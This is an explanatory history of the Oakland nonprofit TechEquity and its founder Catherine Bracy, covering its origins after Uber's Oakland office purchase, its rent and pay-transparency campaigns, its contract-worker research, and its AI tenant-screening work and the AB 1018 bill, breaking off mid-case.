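# TechEquity: its founding by Catherine Bracy and its history as an organization

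## How Catherine Bracy founded TechEquity in Oakland

TechEquity is a nonprofit in Oakland, California, that studies how technology companies affect housing and jobs, and campaigns for laws to spread the industry's gains and curb its harms. Catherine Bracy is its chief executive. Its work now includes "People-First AI" as well as housing and labor, according to the menu of TechEquity's *Press Room*.

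TechEquity started smaller, under the name TechEquity Collaborative, as an association of Oakland tech firms and individuals. It formed in the months after Uber said it would move a few thousand employees into a disused department store downtown. Bracy lived across the street from the building. Her account of that time matches the local reporting fairly well, except that it gets the order of events in the protests wrong.

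### Bracy's work before TechEquity

Bracy had spent the previous few years persuading programmers to write software for a public purpose. In 2012 she directed the San Francisco technology field office of Barack Obama's re-election campaign, the first of its kind in American political history according to her staff biography, TechEquity Collaborative's *Catherine Bracy*. Campaign field offices ordinarily recruit local volunteers to knock on doors and phone voters, but hers recruited from the tech industry. According to a booking agency's profile, Chartwell Speakers' *Catherine Bracy Keynote Speaker*, she built and managed a group of influential supporters from the industry to create software for the national campaign and spread its message on social media.

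Bracy worked from 2013 to 2015, by the agency's dates, at Code for America, a nonprofit that helps governments and citizens use technology to solve community problems, a field known as civic technology. She ran its Brigade program, a network of local volunteer chapters that build tools for their own cities. According to TechEquity, she grew the program to more than 50,000 volunteers in over 80 American cities. She also founded Code for All, which links similar organizations abroad. Apps from Oakland's Brigade chapter, OpenOakland, and from Code for America helped parents find affordable day care and renters find earthquake-safe housing, according to *Seeking ‘Techquity’* in the trade magazine Government Technology.

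By 2015, Bracy knew how to organize tech workers as a constituency. Code for America usually had them fix public services, while TechEquity would organize them to fix the industry that employed them.

### Uber and the Sears building

On September 23, 2015, Uber announced that it had bought the old Sears building in downtown Oakland, a 330,000-square-foot property that the developer, Lane Partners, had renamed Uptown Station (Kokalitcheva, 2015, *Uber just bought a huge office in this city*). Uber paid $123.5 million, almost five times what Lane Partners had paid a year earlier, according to Oakland North's *Oakland residents have a mixed reaction to their new neighbor* (2015). Uber planned to open there in 2017.

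Bracy remembers that Uber planned to bring 2,500 jobs to Oakland. Other reports at the time ranged from 2,000 to 3,000, and any of these numbers would have made Uber the city's largest private employer. Quinn (2016) noted in *With Uber's arrival, Oakland braces itself for the tech hordes* that city leaders put the number of tech jobs in all of Oakland at about 6,500, so the office would have increased that number by roughly a third to a half.

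City officials were pleased, but residents were divided, and several people Oakland North interviewed had mixed feelings. Curtis Forte, a construction worker and lifelong Oakland resident, liked the change he saw downtown but expected that Uber wouldn't hire people like him, and hoped he was wrong. Dawn Phillips of Causa Justa, a housing advocacy group, was more critical, arguing that Uber creates a few good jobs for engineers and marketers but many low-income jobs without union protection. Phillips also argued that rich tech companies moving into city centers had already pushed up property values and forced out longtime residents.

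Oakland already had reason to worry about displacement before Uber came to the city. Government Technology cited an estimate that Oakland was short nearly 60,000 homes, and census figures showing that the Black share of its population fell from 47 percent in the 1980s to about 26 percent in 2014.

Bracy described her reaction on a podcast from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. She grew up outside Detroit in the 1980s, where people would have celebrated a company bringing thousands of good jobs to a struggling downtown. Oakland had the opposite reaction to Uber, and she tried to work out why. She attributes the difference partly to housing. Decades of policy have made it hard to build in California, so growth there enriches existing property owners in a way it does not in Michigan. She also attributes it to a change in labor, since Detroit residents could assume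 that jobs at a car company would be good because they would be union jobs, but by 2015 nobody could assume that about a new employer.

Bracy held tech only partly responsible for this. The industry rose to prominence at the height of deregulation, she said, and any industry rising then might have had much the same effect. But she faulted tech for never getting "the civic bug", the sense among earlier business leaders that they owed something to the places where they built their companies, whether they liked it or not.

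In an interview for the MacArthur Foundation's *Safeguards for Tech’s Shadow Workforce*, Bracy said more bluntly that marginalized people in West Oakland knew the new jobs were not for them and that the more likely result was higher rents and displacement. On this view, they had good reason to be hostile to tech, and anyone who wanted them to welcome it would have to change the conditions they faced. She told EFF that the two most important conditions are whether people can afford to live near the new opportunities and whether the ordinary jobs in a booming economy, such as teaching, nursing and road work, can support a family. TechEquity still works on housing and labor. Bracy gave both interviews years afterwards, however, and may have reached some of this reasoning later than 2015.

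Bracy's account of the protests does not match the dates. She told EFF that the announcement met organized protest, "a campaign called No Uber Oakland". Marinova (2017) reported in *‘No Uber Oakland’ Coalition Releases a List of 10 Demands* that the campaign appeared in June 2017. That was some twenty months after the announcement and well over a year after TechEquity was up and running. An earlier action fits better, though TechEquity already existed by then too. According to Workers World's *Oakland, Calif., activists occupy City Hall to protest gentrification*, activists occupied City Hall for more than an hour on a June 17, apparently in 2016, at the end of a week of protests against displacement and against businesses like Uber moving in "with almost no accountability". In the first week after the announcement, Oakland North found worry, some hope, and a passerby's scrawl in permanent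 marker on the building's window.

Neighbors may well have protested without newspaper coverage. Still, Bracy seems to have described nearly two years of opposition as if it happened all at once, and No Uber Oakland, at least, cannot have prompted the founding.

In March 2017 Uber cut the number of people it would move to Oakland to a few hundred (200 to 300, according to KTVU's *Community group 'No Uber Oakland' plans to hold company accountable*). In response, a coalition called No Uber Oakland formed. Despite its name, it wanted Uber to commit to concrete plans, and it issued ten demands, including local hiring, affordable housing, better treatment of drivers and a community advisory board. By August Uber was looking to sell the building, saying that it wanted to strengthen its finances. That December, with the renovation still unfinished, the real estate company CIM Group bought it for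 a reported $180 million, $56.5 million more than Uber had paid, according to Hoodline's *Uber Sells Uptown Station Building For $180M* (2017). Uber never moved in, as Institutional Real Estate Americas noted, so Oakland never found out whether Bracy's neighbors were right about how 2,500 Uber jobs would affect them.

### A membership body for Oakland's tech sector

The office of Oakland's mayor, Libby Schaaf, used the word "Tech-quity" for what she wanted from the tech industry in the City of Oakland's *Mayor Schaaf Announces Commitment to Bring Tech-quity to Oakland*, released in August 2015, the month before Uber's announcement. Soon after Uber's announcement, Schaaf explained the idea at the summit of Code for America, Bracy's employer. She said government should hold a deliberate conversation with tech companies about being diverse, inclusive and more mission-driven.

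She could offer little more than a conversation. Uber had asked for no tax breaks or exceptions, she told Government Technology, "so there's nothing I can force them to do". A city can attach conditions to a subsidy, but Oakland had granted none, so it had to rely on goodwill. TechEquity, which had no formal tie to the city, set out to organize it.

By March 2016 the group had about 15 member firms and Bracy was its managing director. She told Quinn that members would commit to standards built around techquity. These were not yet settled, but candidates included hiring a diverse workforce, identifying future jobs that local people could train for, buying local services and playing a larger part in the community. Government Technology also listed investment in youth education and affordable broadband. Bracy thought much of this would be cheap and "super easy to do" for a company that arrived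 with goodwill. It is unclear whether the group finished its list or got any firm to sign it.

One member's argument explains why an association seemed the right form. Darrell Jones III headed business development at Clef, a seven-person internet security startup in downtown Oakland. Asked what harm such a firm could do, he said the harm happens in the aggregate, when many companies like his move in and take over. If that is right, no small firm can do much by behaving well alone, and there is some point in getting them all to make commitments together. Quinn admired the effort but doubted that such commitments would accomplish much, and she worried that the rhetoric would scare off employers.

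Individuals could join as well as companies. An early sign-up page, which had a form for people to apply, described the TechEquity Collaborative as a membership organization working for an "inclusive, representative and community-oriented tech ecosystem in Oakland". At one of its monthly meetups, a panel made up mostly of founders of local companies discussed the internal barriers that keep firms from adopting better policies, and what to do when best efforts bring no change, so the organizers evidently shared some of Quinn's doubts.

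The group was also moving toward politics. In October 2016 it charged $20 for a panel, moderated by Bracy, on seven local ballot measures, including affordable housing, renter protections, transit and a police commission, according to the Kapor Center's *Oakland Tech Equity Collaborative* (2016). The following April it held a launch party for a membership program. In the invitation, the Kapor Center's *TechEquity Collaborative Member Launch Party* (2017), the group's focus had widened from Oakland to the whole Bay Area, and its aim had shifted from company pledges to "change in policy areas like housing, workforce development and access to technology".

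TechEquity's *Who We Are* now says the organization began to find out how everyone could gain from tech's growth. Bracy's account on the EFF podcast is narrower and probably closer to how it felt in 2016. She wanted to know why tech was absent from discussions of the big civic issues in the cities where its companies had their headquarters.

### The founding date

TechEquity gives two different years for its own founding. Its website gives 2016, as do the MacArthur Foundation and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *TechEquity*, while TechEquity Collaborative's *2024-2026 Strategic Plan* gives 2017. Government Technology, writing within about a year of the Uber purchase, gave 2015. The present corporation dates from 2020.

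The earliest firm record of the name TechEquity Collaborative is from February 2016, when a group called Qeyno Labs announced Tech EQuity Week, a festival of talks and hackathons in Oakland. The announcement, bdpatoday's *Tech EQuity Week (TEQWeek) Launches Inaugural Gathering of High-Profile Tech Organizations*, lists the collaborative as a partner but does not mention Bracy, so this may have been a different organization with the same name.

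TechEquity was almost certainly one continuous group. Quinn interviewed Bracy as head of the "new" TechEquity Collaborative on March 23, about a month later. Qeyno Labs' *TEQWeek Commencement Gala* lists Jones, whom TechEquity names as a co-founder, on the bill for the festival's opening night. Bracy was still in charge at the ballot-measure evening that October, and the group kept its name through the party of April 2017. However, the shared people and purpose do not make it the same legal entity as the corporation of 2020.

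The strategic plan's date of 2017 most likely reflects the launch of the membership program that April, when the organizers were still calling TechEquity "a new organization", but this is a guess, and TechEquity has not explained the date. It also doesn't quite fit the plan's own account, which traces the early organizing of tech workers to the mood after the elections of late 2016. As for 2015, Bracy and others may have begun talking that autumn, soon after Uber's announcement, and a reporter could fairly have called that a founding, but no document from 2015 that names the group has been found. The best single date is early 2016.

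### Founder or co-founder

Bracy did not found TechEquity alone, according to the organization's earlier account. In an April 2020 press release, the TechEquity Collaborative called her "Executive Director and Co-Founder". The EFF podcast and the Chartwell Speakers profile also call her co-founder. More recent biographies, including those from her publisher and from TechEquity itself, call her the founder. Data & Society's *Catherine Bracy* uses "Founder" in the heading and "co-founder" in the text below it.

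Jones is the only other founder named in these sources. TechEquity Collaborative's *Darrell Jones III* lists him as "a Co-Founder", and the notice for an early meetup gave him the same title while he was still at Clef, so it wasn't added in hindsight. His experience was different from Bracy's. He helped run Clef's community dinners, where people from local startups met, and co-organized the Oakland Summit on Blacks in Tech. Harshaw (2015), in a Youth Radio report on race and the tech firms arriving in Oakland, criticized the dinners, arguing that equity would mean a real place for Oaklanders at the table in tech companies, "and not just for a weekly dinner". TechEquity at least tried to address that criticism by asking companies to change how they hired.

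"Co-founder" is therefore the more accurate title for Bracy, and "founder" is best read as shorthand for the person who has led the organization throughout. It is not known how she and Jones divided the early work, or whether anyone else could also be called a co-founder. Clef became part of the software company Twilio in February 2017, two months before the launch party, and it is unclear how long Jones stayed involved after that.

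## From rent campaigns to contract workers, 2017 to 2023

For the first few years after its membership launch in April 2017, TechEquity campaigned mainly on housing and helped pass a statewide limit on rent increases. It then began advocating for contract workers inside tech companies. It tried to persuade the companies and the legislature at the same time, but only the legislature acted.

### Tech workers and the "linchpin issue"

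Bracy called housing "the linchpin issue" in her interview for the MacArthur Foundation. Rising rents were the main way the tech boom could hurt the people it had left out, as Uber's prospective neighbors had feared. If well-paid newcomers bid up rents, a nurse whose pay hasn't changed is worse off, even though no company has mistreated her.

TechEquity recruited tech workers after the 2016 votes in the United States and Britain. Its strategic plan describes them as newly aware of their political influence. TechEquity tried to turn their attention to the cities where their companies were based, and it claims to have mobilized over 7,000 of them. The plan doesn't define "mobilized", which could mean anything from testifying at a hearing to joining a mailing list, so the figure doesn't show how many people campaigned.

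TechEquity Collaborative's *Guide to Local Ballot Initiatives* (2018) covered the county and regional measures on the June ballot in San Francisco and Alameda counties, and recommended how to vote on those related to the group's priorities.

That November, TechEquity backed Proposition C, a San Francisco tax on large businesses to pay for housing and homeless services. This was a shift from its early approach of asking firms for voluntary good conduct. The rate was 0.175 to 0.69 percent of gross income for businesses with annual turnover above $50 million, plus a 1.5 percent payroll tax on certain companies with $1 billion in turnover (Laursen 2018, *San Francisco Voters Back ‘Robin Hood’ Tax On Business*). The city expected to raise $250 million to $300 million a year, enough to roughly double its spending on homelessness (Detrick 2018, *Marc Benioff Is Backing a Bill to Fight Homelessness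 in San Francisco*). TechEquity's communications director, Marion Wellington, spoke to a crowd in support of the measure, which won 60 percent of the vote. Its backers also included the city's Coalition on Homelessness and Marc Benioff, co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, so TechEquity's contribution was probably modest.

TechEquity also tried to bring together two camps in California housing politics. Tenant advocates want to stop displacement and often distrust new development, while YIMBYs ("yes in my backyard") want many more homes and often worry that rent limits discourage building. TechEquity's housing agenda gave equal weight to protecting renters and promoting construction. The 2019 rent law offers something to both camps because it caps rents but exempts new buildings, though no evidence links that compromise to TechEquity in particular.

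### The Tenant Protection Act of 2019

The Tenant Protection Act began as two bills. In May 2019, AB 1482 would have capped rent increases, while AB 1481 would have required landlords to have a good reason, or "just cause", for evicting a tenant, according to the California State Assembly's *Legislators Announce Amendments to Tenant Protection Bills* (2019). The two rules depend on each other. A landlord who can evict at will can get around a rent cap by replacing the tenant and charging the next one more. A just-cause rule alone would still let him force a tenant out by doubling the rent. The final version of AB 1482 contained both rules, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 8, 2019.

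The rent cap, in the California Legislature's *AB-1482 Tenant Protection Act of 2019* (2019), works like this:

maximum increase over 12 months = 5% + local inflation, or 10%, whichever is lower

Inflation here means the change in the regional consumer price index from one April to the next. Landlords must calculate the increase from the lowest rent charged in the previous 12 months, so they can't raise the rent in spring and then base a fall increase on the higher rent. They may split the permitted increase into at most two steps.

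For example, the landlord of a $2,000-a-month Oakland apartment in a building that opened in 2000 can raise the rent by up to $176 in September 2026, to $2,176. The California Department of Justice lists a cap of 8.8 percent for the San Francisco Area, which includes Oakland, for increases that start between August 2026 and July 2027. That is the basic 5 percent plus inflation of 3.8 percent. A year earlier the cap was 6.3 percent, or $126. If inflation went above 5 percent, the cap would be 10 percent, or $200.

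These are large increases for a law against rent gouging to allow, and many tenants in Oakland have better protection from the city. If the same apartment were in a building from before 1983, Oakland's ordinance would generally limit the increase to 2.3 percent, or $46. The state law matters more for newer buildings and for cities with no rent control. It helps people stay in their homes but does little for those looking for one, because it doesn't limit the rent a landlord sets for a new tenant.

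Once a tenant has lived in a home for 12 months, the landlord must state a cause to evict them. The cause can be the tenant's fault, such as unpaid rent, a serious breach of the lease or criminal activity on the property. It can also be a no-fault cause, such as the owner or a close relative wanting to move in, or the owner planning to take the home off the rental market, demolish it or substantially remodel it. In no-fault cases, the landlord must pay the tenant one month's rent or waive the last month's, or the eviction notice is void.

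The Act exempts housing built in the previous 15 years, so a building that opened in 2011 came under the law in 2026. It also exempts housing already restricted to lower-income tenants, duplexes where the owner lives in the other unit, and most single-family homes and condominiums not owned by a corporation or real estate investment trust. The protections narrowed during negotiations. The May versions would have exempted only buildings up to ten years old and protected tenants from eviction after six months rather than twelve. Even so, Public Advocates' *Keep Families Home* cites an estimate that the law covers more than 8 million renters.

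### TechEquity's share of the credit

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organization that formally backs it and works for its passage, while the legislator who carries it is its author. TechEquity correctly says it co-sponsored the Act. PolicyLink's *The Keep Families Home Coalition Applauds Passage of the California Tenant Protection* names seven sponsors: TechEquity, PolicyLink, ACCE Action, Public Advocates, PICO California, SEIU California and the Western Center on Law and Poverty. Public Advocates gives the same list.

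TechEquity claims more in its strategic plan, writing that its work with tech workers "resulted in the passage" of the Act. But the seven sponsors led a coalition of over 157 organizations, and one of them was the state branch of a very large union. TechEquity was the only sponsor from the tech industry, and its voice may have been useful to a coalition that wanted to show that businesses, too, supported renters. This was a real contribution, but there is no good evidence that the bill would have failed without it.

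In the plan, TechEquity also calls the Act the biggest single expansion of renter protections in American history, but it doesn't explain how it measured the Act against earlier laws. In *Governor Newsom Statement on Passage of Strongest Package of Renter Protections* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2019), Newsom called it "the strongest package in America", comparing California with other states at the time.

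TechEquity kept working on the Act after it passed because it found that the law helped only renters who knew their rights. To check a rent increase by hand, a tenant has to know the building's age, what kind of owner it has, the region's inflation rate and whether a stricter local rule applies. TechEquity's volunteer programmers built the Tenant Protections Calculator with the ACCE Institute so renters could check whether an increase was legal. With this project, TechEquity returned to the civic technology Bracy had promoted at Code for America. TechEquity says the calculator has helped tens of thousands of Californians enforce their rights, though a tenant who finds an illegal increase still has to confront the landlord to enforce them.

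The Act expires on January 1, 2030. A later bill, AB 1157, would have made it permanent, extended it to more renters and lowered the cap, but it stalled in January 2026 after opposition from landlord groups and the building trades, KQED reported. CalMatters' *AB 1157* (2025) lists the bill as failed as of February 2.

### From tech's neighbors to its contract workers

When Covid lockdowns sent tech workers home, many left the Bay Area, and TechEquity lost much of the basis for its early organizing, which had asked them to care about the neighborhoods around their offices. TechEquity reconsidered its purpose and decided to look beyond the industry's physical presence, at how tech companies treated their own workers and how their products affected other people. This new focus led to its research on tenant screening products and to the Contract Worker Disparity Project, which it launched in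 2021.

The project used "contract workers" mainly to mean people who do their daily work for a tech company but are employed by a staffing agency or other outside firm. In March 2019 Google had 121,000 contract workers and 102,000 direct employees, according to *Shining a Light on Tech’s Shadow Workforce* (Gordon, 2022). Samantha Gordon ran TechEquity's programs and had spent over twelve years at the service workers' union SEIU.

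Unions were already organizing the cafeteria workers and shuttle drivers on tech campuses. TechEquity Collaborative's *Announcing the Contract Worker Disparity Project* set out to study people "a rung or two above" them, such as content moderators, data analysts and event planners. One content moderator, whom TechEquity calls Jackie, had an advanced degree, reviewed several hundred cases a day, and earned less than half of what direct employees in similar jobs made, based on salaries listed on Glassdoor. She found out only 24 hours ahead whether she could spend Christmas with her family.

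TechEquity wanted to know how contract workers' pay compared with that of direct employees, who the workers were, whether their jobs led to permanent ones, and whether they felt able to complain. Official statistics couldn't answer these questions. TechEquity Collaborative's *A Broken Career Ladder* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics records workers by role and by employer. A contract worker's employer is the agency, so a contract moderator at a tech company doesn't show up as a tech worker. The project therefore combined interviews and its own survey with existing data and research. It published a series of papers starting in May 2021 and a full report in 2022.

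### What the survey found

In October 2021, TechEquity Collaborative published *Separate and Unequal*, a paper written with the diversity group Project Include. It compared the survey's first respondents with 2014 federal figures on the tech workforce.

| Group | Contract workers surveyed, 2021 | Tech workforce, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 36% |
| White | 57.6% | 68.5% |
| Asian | 18.25% | 14% |
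| Hispanic or Latino | 17.5% | 8% |
| Black | 9.8% | 7.4% |

TechEquity concluded that women and people of color are overrepresented in contract work. The figures support this less strongly than they appear to. The baseline was seven years old, and survey respondents could pick more than one race, which pushes up every group's share. The paper also doesn't give the number of respondents. Its smallest figure, 0.72 percent for Pacific Islanders, implies at least about 138, and TechEquity later called this the largest survey ever of tech's contingent workers. Recruitment is a bigger concern, because TechEquity had publicly invited contract workers with "a story to tell" to come forward, which tends to attract people with a grievance.

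The finding on gender is the least certain. Trusaic (2023), a company that sells workplace equity software, analyzed the contingent tech workforce with the data firm Revelio Labs and found that most of it was male. Trusaic had supported TechEquity's pay transparency bill, and it agreed that contract workers earn less.

TechEquity has better evidence on pay. Its 2022 report found that contract workers earned 75 cents on average for every dollar paid to direct employees, according to TechEquity's *Inside Tech's Shadow Workforce* (2024). A study of Silicon Valley by Benner and Neering, described by UC Santa Cruz (2016), had put the figure at 70 percent. The gap varies by job. Three quarters of the software developers who gave a salary in the early survey made less than $86,000, which put them in the bottom quarter of their field. Data analysts, however, often reported hourly pay around the middle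 of theirs.

Benefits widened the gap, as a third of the respondents received none, whereas only 11 percent of direct tech employees lacked paid time off and 13 percent lacked health insurance. Natalie Foster, an Aspen Institute fellow who also advised TechEquity, highlighted another finding from the 2022 report, that contract workers of color were less likely than white contract workers to move into direct employment.

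The interviews are most useful for explaining why companies keep contract workers apart from direct employees. Under American labor law, two businesses that share control over someone's job can both count as the employer, with the duties of one. Microsoft reached an expensive settlement in 2000 after long-serving "temporary" workers sued it in the 1990s for the benefits its direct employees got. According to TechEquity Collaborative's *Contract Working Conditions in Tech*, companies have since guarded against such claims by splitting management with the staffing agency. A manager at the tech company directs the work, while the agency handles pay, leave and complaints. Contract workers get different badges, and companies often keep them out of staff meetings.

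A contract worker called Dat planned their company's retreat and then wasn't allowed to go. Complaining is also risky for contract workers, because their contracts often run for only a few months and the tech company can decline to renew them without giving a reason. In Project Include's data, 29 percent of contract workers felt they had the company's support to call out harassment, compared with 55 percent of direct employees.

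TechEquity interviewed 48 more current and former contract workers at the end of 2023. Nearly half described the experience as negative or very negative, and a fifth described it as positive. Three quarters wouldn't recommend contract work unless there was no other option. TechEquity took this as a sign that contract jobs were getting worse, since the workers it heard from in 2022 had been more willing to recommend them with caveats. But the two groups were different people, and 48 is a small sample for identifying a trend.

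### The pay transparency law of 2022

TechEquity used the research to argue for SB 1162, the Pay Transparency for Pay Equity Act, which Newsom signed on September 27, 2022. Under the best-known part of the law, employers with 15 or more employees must include a salary range in job postings, and employers must tell current employees the pay scale for their own job if they ask, according to TechEquity Collaborative's *Pay Transparency is Law in California!*.

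The part of SB 1162 that came from the contract work project concerns reporting to the state. California already required large employers to report pay by race, sex and job type, but the reports left out many agency workers. Under the bill, a company with 100 or more workers hired through labor contractors must file a separate report on them with the state's Civil Rights Department and name the contractors, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1162* (2022), an analysis of the bill as amended that August. An employer that doesn't file can face a penalty of up to $100 per employee, and up to $200 for later violations, according to Akin Gump's *California Passes SB 1162, Expanding Pay Data Reporting and Pay Transparency*. A company with 5,000 employees could therefore face a penalty of up to $500,000 for a first failure.

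While the bill was in the Senate, Gordon wrote that it would make companies' pay reports public so that workers could see the gaps for themselves. The Assembly removed this requirement, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1162* (2023). State officials can compare a company's contract workers with its direct employees, but the workers can't look up the report. This was a serious loss for a transparency law, and TechEquity called for a "renewed push" on transparency in its press release on the signing.

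TechEquity says it "led the passage" of the law. It was one of five official sponsors, along with the California Employment Lawyers Association, Equal Rights Advocates, the National Employment Law Project and a state commission on women and girls. Its claim to a leading role is still stronger here than for the rent law, because the contract worker provisions closely match its own research. Senator Monique Limón, who wrote the bill, called that research "instrumental" in exposing the disparities, but the quote comes from TechEquity's own *2022 Annual Report*, which was likely to include praise.

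### The caste discrimination bill

The strategic plan is also misleading about SB 403, a bill against caste discrimination that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2023. The plan lists "first-of-their-kind bills to outlaw caste discrimination" among the legislation TechEquity had been "able to pass". Caste is a system of inherited social rank, found especially in South Asia, and it can affect how people are treated at tech companies with many South Asian employees. SB 403 would have added caste to the definition of ancestry in California's civil rights law, making California the first state to name it explicitly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Vetoes California’s First-in-Nation Ban on Caste Bias* (2023).

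The legislature passed SB 403, but Newsom vetoed it on October 7, 2023. DW's *California governor vetoes caste discrimination bill* (2023) reported that he called the bill "unnecessary" because existing law already prohibited caste discrimination. TechEquity's wording is defensible only if "pass" means passing the legislature, and few readers would take it that way in a list that also includes the rent and pay laws. TechEquity may have drafted the passage before the veto, but the plan covers 2024 to 2026 and should have mentioned the veto.

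### Why TechEquity gave up on voluntary standards

When TechEquity announced the contract worker project, it planned to partner with tech companies. It wrote that many of them "simply don't understand the ramifications of their practices" and would come to see the value of treating contract workers better. TechEquity Collaborative's *Responsible Contracting Standard* (2022), released that January, explained how to do so.

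Under the standard, companies should require agencies to pay at least a local living wage and offer health coverage comparable to that of direct employees. They should also make agencies disclose their markup, the difference between what the company pays for a worker's time and what the worker receives. Contract workers should be able to attend all-staff meetings, apply for jobs on internal boards and make confidential complaints, preferably to an independent investigator. Companies should audit their agencies every year and drop or fine those that break the rules. Companies could start the process of adopting the standard by emailing TechEquity.

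None of this was binding, and companies didn't adopt it. TechEquity wrote in its strategic plan that they "agreed in principle" but "ultimately were unwilling to make changes". It had the same experience with a standard it wrote for property technology companies. TechEquity didn't name the companies or explain their reasons in the plan.

TechEquity's own research suggests some likely reasons. Contract workers are cheaper and easier to let go. Inviting them to staff meetings and opening internal job boards to them would also weaken the separation that companies had set up to avoid being treated as joint employers. In a later article, TechEquity cited multimillion-dollar settlements as proof that staffing agencies don't really shield companies from liability. But a company's lawyers could respond to those settlements by separating contract workers and employees even more carefully. If these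 were the companies' reasons, they understood their practices quite well, and explaining the ramifications to them would not have been enough.

Companies had made smaller changes before. Microsoft began requiring 15 days of paid leave for its suppliers' workers in 2015 and added parental leave in 2018, and Google adopted minimum standards for contract workers after pressure from its workforce. But these voluntary changes were piecemeal, and a company that went much further than its competitors would bear the cost alone. TechEquity's Oakland association had tried to solve the same problem by getting firms to act together. A law does this more reliably because it also binds companies that would never have joined.

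The voluntary standard had asked companies to publish pay rates in job descriptions and to collect pay data from their staffing agencies. Within nine months, a state law, SB 1162, required large companies to do versions of both.

TechEquity's turn to regulation built on earlier work. It had sponsored the rent law in 2019 and had planned to seek legislation for contract workers from the start of the project. After Twitter laid off thousands of people in November 2022, including contract workers who got no notice or severance, TechEquity went straight to legislation, supporting a bill to give contract workers 90 days' warning. It abandoned the idea that companies would move first. It now aims to change public opinion and the rules for the whole industry, and keeps its voluntary standards ready for companies that need help complying.

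## The move into AI accountability, 2021 to 2026

TechEquity came to AI through its work on the rental market. In 2021, as it started its research on contract workers, it also began looking at property technology, or "proptech", the software and financial products that companies sell to landlords, renters and home buyers. Its staff met with dozens of proptech companies and urged them to reduce the risk of worsening inequality, according to TechEquity Collaborative's strategic plan. The same kind of persuasion failed with contract work, and in both areas TechEquity ended up asking for a law.

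### Tenant screening

By the time TechEquity Collaborative published *The Promise and Perils of Residential Proptech* (2023), it had chosen tenant screening as its next research subject. Landlords have long checked applicants' credit and references. Newer screening products turn those records into a score or a recommendation to accept or reject the applicant, so the landlord doesn't have to read the file.

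TechEquity and Wonyoung So, a researcher at MIT, surveyed more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California to learn how common these products were and how they affected renters. *Screened Out of Housing*, published in July 2024, reported that 57.5 percent of the landlords had received screening reports that used AI, and that 37 percent followed a report's recommendation without reviewing it further. Only 3 percent of the renters could name the company that had screened them. TechEquity concluded that AI screening places the greatest burden on renters who are already the most vulnerable.

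TechEquity (2025) repeated the survey in Georgia and North Carolina, with 600 tenants and 100 landlords in each state, and got much the same answers.

| Landlords surveyed | Received AI screening reports | Followed recommendations without review |
|---|---|---|
| California | 57.5% | 37% |
| Georgia | 65% | 38% |
| North Carolina | 63% | 35% |

TechEquity cautioned that the follow-up samples were modest. With 100 landlords, the margin of error is about nine percentage points even if the sample is random, so Georgia's higher figure may be due to chance. The similarity between the states is more interesting because it suggests that California's landlords aren't unusual.

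A survey like this is good evidence of what people do and what they don't know, but much weaker evidence of whether the scores are wrong or discriminatory. To test that, a researcher would need the screening companies' data on whom they rejected and how similar tenants turned out, and hardly any renters know which company to ask. This lack of information explains why TechEquity emphasized disclosure so heavily in the law it later sponsored.

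### Principles and new programs

TechEquity's *AI Policy Principles* (2024), published four months before the survey, set out a general position based on the research on screening and contract work. It says that people affected by AI should have a say in the technology that governs their access to jobs, housing and health care. It also says that companies should have to demonstrate that their tools don't cause harm, and that regulators and private citizens should be able to hold them to it. It calls on governments to address concentrated power in the industry through antitrust enforcement, limits on the sale of data and perhaps some public ownership.

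The paper proposes a few outright bans, including one on social scoring. It also argues that nobody should need deep technical expertise to take part in these debates, because someone who has been turned down for an apartment by an algorithm knows something the algorithm's developers don't.

The burden of proof is the most demanding of these ideas. No test can show that a scoring tool will never hurt anyone, so a law would have to specify what companies must test for and what they must do with the results. TechEquity did not specify these requirements in the principles, but tried to do so in the bill it sponsored the following year.

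TechEquity also planned to study software that helps employers hire, rate, discipline and fire people. This work, called the Tech, Bias, and Labor Initiative, was due to start in 2024 and would focus on the dominant vendors and the data they hold on workers. The contract worker project would expand to cover the people who train and moderate AI models. Mortgage lenders have to report data that regulators can check for discrimination, but nobody collects the equivalent for the country's 44 million renters, so in 2023 TechEquity began a separate project to collect public records on the rental market.

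TechEquity also planned a program on venture capital for 2025. Bracy made the case for it in *World Eaters* (2025), arguing that venture investors need a few enormous successes to cover their many failures, and so push companies to put growth above everything else. In its strategic plan, TechEquity holds this pressure "largely responsible" for eroding labor standards and for speculation in housing, though Bracy had also blamed California's housing policy.

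### What AB 1018 would have required

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1018 in February 2025, her third attempt at a law on automated decisions after AB 331 and AB 2930. TechEquity Action, a nonprofit focused on lobbying that Bracy also heads, sponsored the bill with the union SEIU California.

The bill dealt with software that produces a simple output about a person, such as a score, a classification or a recommendation, to assist or replace human judgment. By the last version, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1018*, it covered such a system only if the system used someone's personal information to evaluate them or predict something about them, and only if the result fed into a "consequential decision". That meant a decision about a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for one of these:

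- employment, including pay, schedules, discipline and firing
- education, including admissions and financial aid
- housing, including rentals, appraisals and subsidies
- health care and health insurance
- financial services
- government benefits or services
- other insurance

The bill didn't cover spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters or a standard consumer credit score by itself. According to an Assembly committee analysis, it generally covered tenant screening that ran an applicant's background information through an algorithm to produce a score or a yes-or-no recommendation, but not screening that merely compiled the information.

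The bill divided its duties between developers, who make the software, and "deployers", such as landlords, who use it on people. Both groups' duties changed a great deal between September 2025 and the final text of August 28, 2026.

| | September 2025 | August 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by developers | Impact assessment before release and every year | None |
| Independent audit | From 2030 | None |
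| Explanation afterwards | Within 5 days of any consequential decision | Within 30 days, only if the outcome is adverse |
| Correction and appeal | All deployers | Deployers with more than 25 employees, adverse outcomes only |
| State agencies | Covered | Not covered |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, local prosecutors, Civil Rights Department, Labor Commissioner | Attorney general only |

The earlier version centered on an impact assessment. For each intended use, a developer had to document how accurate the system was, whether it was likely to affect protected groups differently, and whether the company had considered alternatives that wouldn't. The final version mostly required developers to give their customers instructions and technical information. The maximum penalty stayed at $25,000 per violation.

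Mary Louis's case shows what the final version would have meant for a renter. Louis applied for an apartment, and the management company turned her down after using a screening service called SafeRent. She appealed with references from two landlords showing that she had paid her rent early or on time for 16 years. According to Fortune (2024), the company replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome" of the screening. Louis had a housing voucher, was looking after her granddaughter, and had already given notice on her old home.

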